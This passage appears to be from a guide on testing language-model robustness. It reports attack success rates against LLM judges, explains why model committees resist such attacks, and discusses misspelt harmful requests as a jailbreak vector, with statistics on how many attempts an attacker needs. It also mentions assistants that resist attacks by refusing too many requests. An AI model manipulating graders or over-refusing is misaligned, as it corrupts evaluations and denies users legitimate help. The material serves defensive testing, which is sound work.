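Another option is to send the same unaltered message to several different models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* tested this on models that grade other models' answers, using attacks meant to manipulate the grade. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven models.

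The usual mathematical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Gemma fails the second condition because the attacks fooled it 73.8% of the time. If seven independent voters were each fooled that often, the majority would be fooled about 92% of the time. The committee must therefore have gained from members that resisted the attacks better than Gemma did. Sending altered copies of a prompt to a single model can't provide this benefit, because that model's weaknesses affect every vote.

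### What a tester may infer

If typos greatly reduce a model's performance on ordinary tasks, that is a good reason to add misspelt harmful requests to the jailbreak test, because the same typos may also affect refusals. This drop isn't evidence that the model will give harmful help, since a model that misreads a request may produce something useless.

A small drop in performance from typos shows that the software still does its ordinary work under the changes tested. It doesn't count as a jailbreak test, even if the tester also tries random rewordings of a harmful request. If 1,000 such rewordings produce no harmful reply, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who adapts to the replies might need far fewer attempts.

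Conversely, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the assistant can handle misspelt complaints. The assistant may resist attacks because it refuses too many requests or can't read disguised ones. The bank can check this by running the typo test on ordinary messages and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

A high attack success rate doesn't mean that the bank's complaint sorter is unreliable, because the same model may sort misspelt complaints very well. But if the successful attacks used a change that customers also make, such as typing without spaces, the tester should try that change on ordinary complaints.

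The bank can also check whether the two kinds of failure are linked in its own assistant. It could take 200 ordinary messages and 200 harmful requests of similar length, add typos to both sets with the same program and settings, and count how many replies change in each set. If typos cause many wrong answers but no new harmful replies, improving the spelling corrector may be enough. If they cause new harmful replies while the ordinary answers stay correct, the developer needs to work on the refusals.
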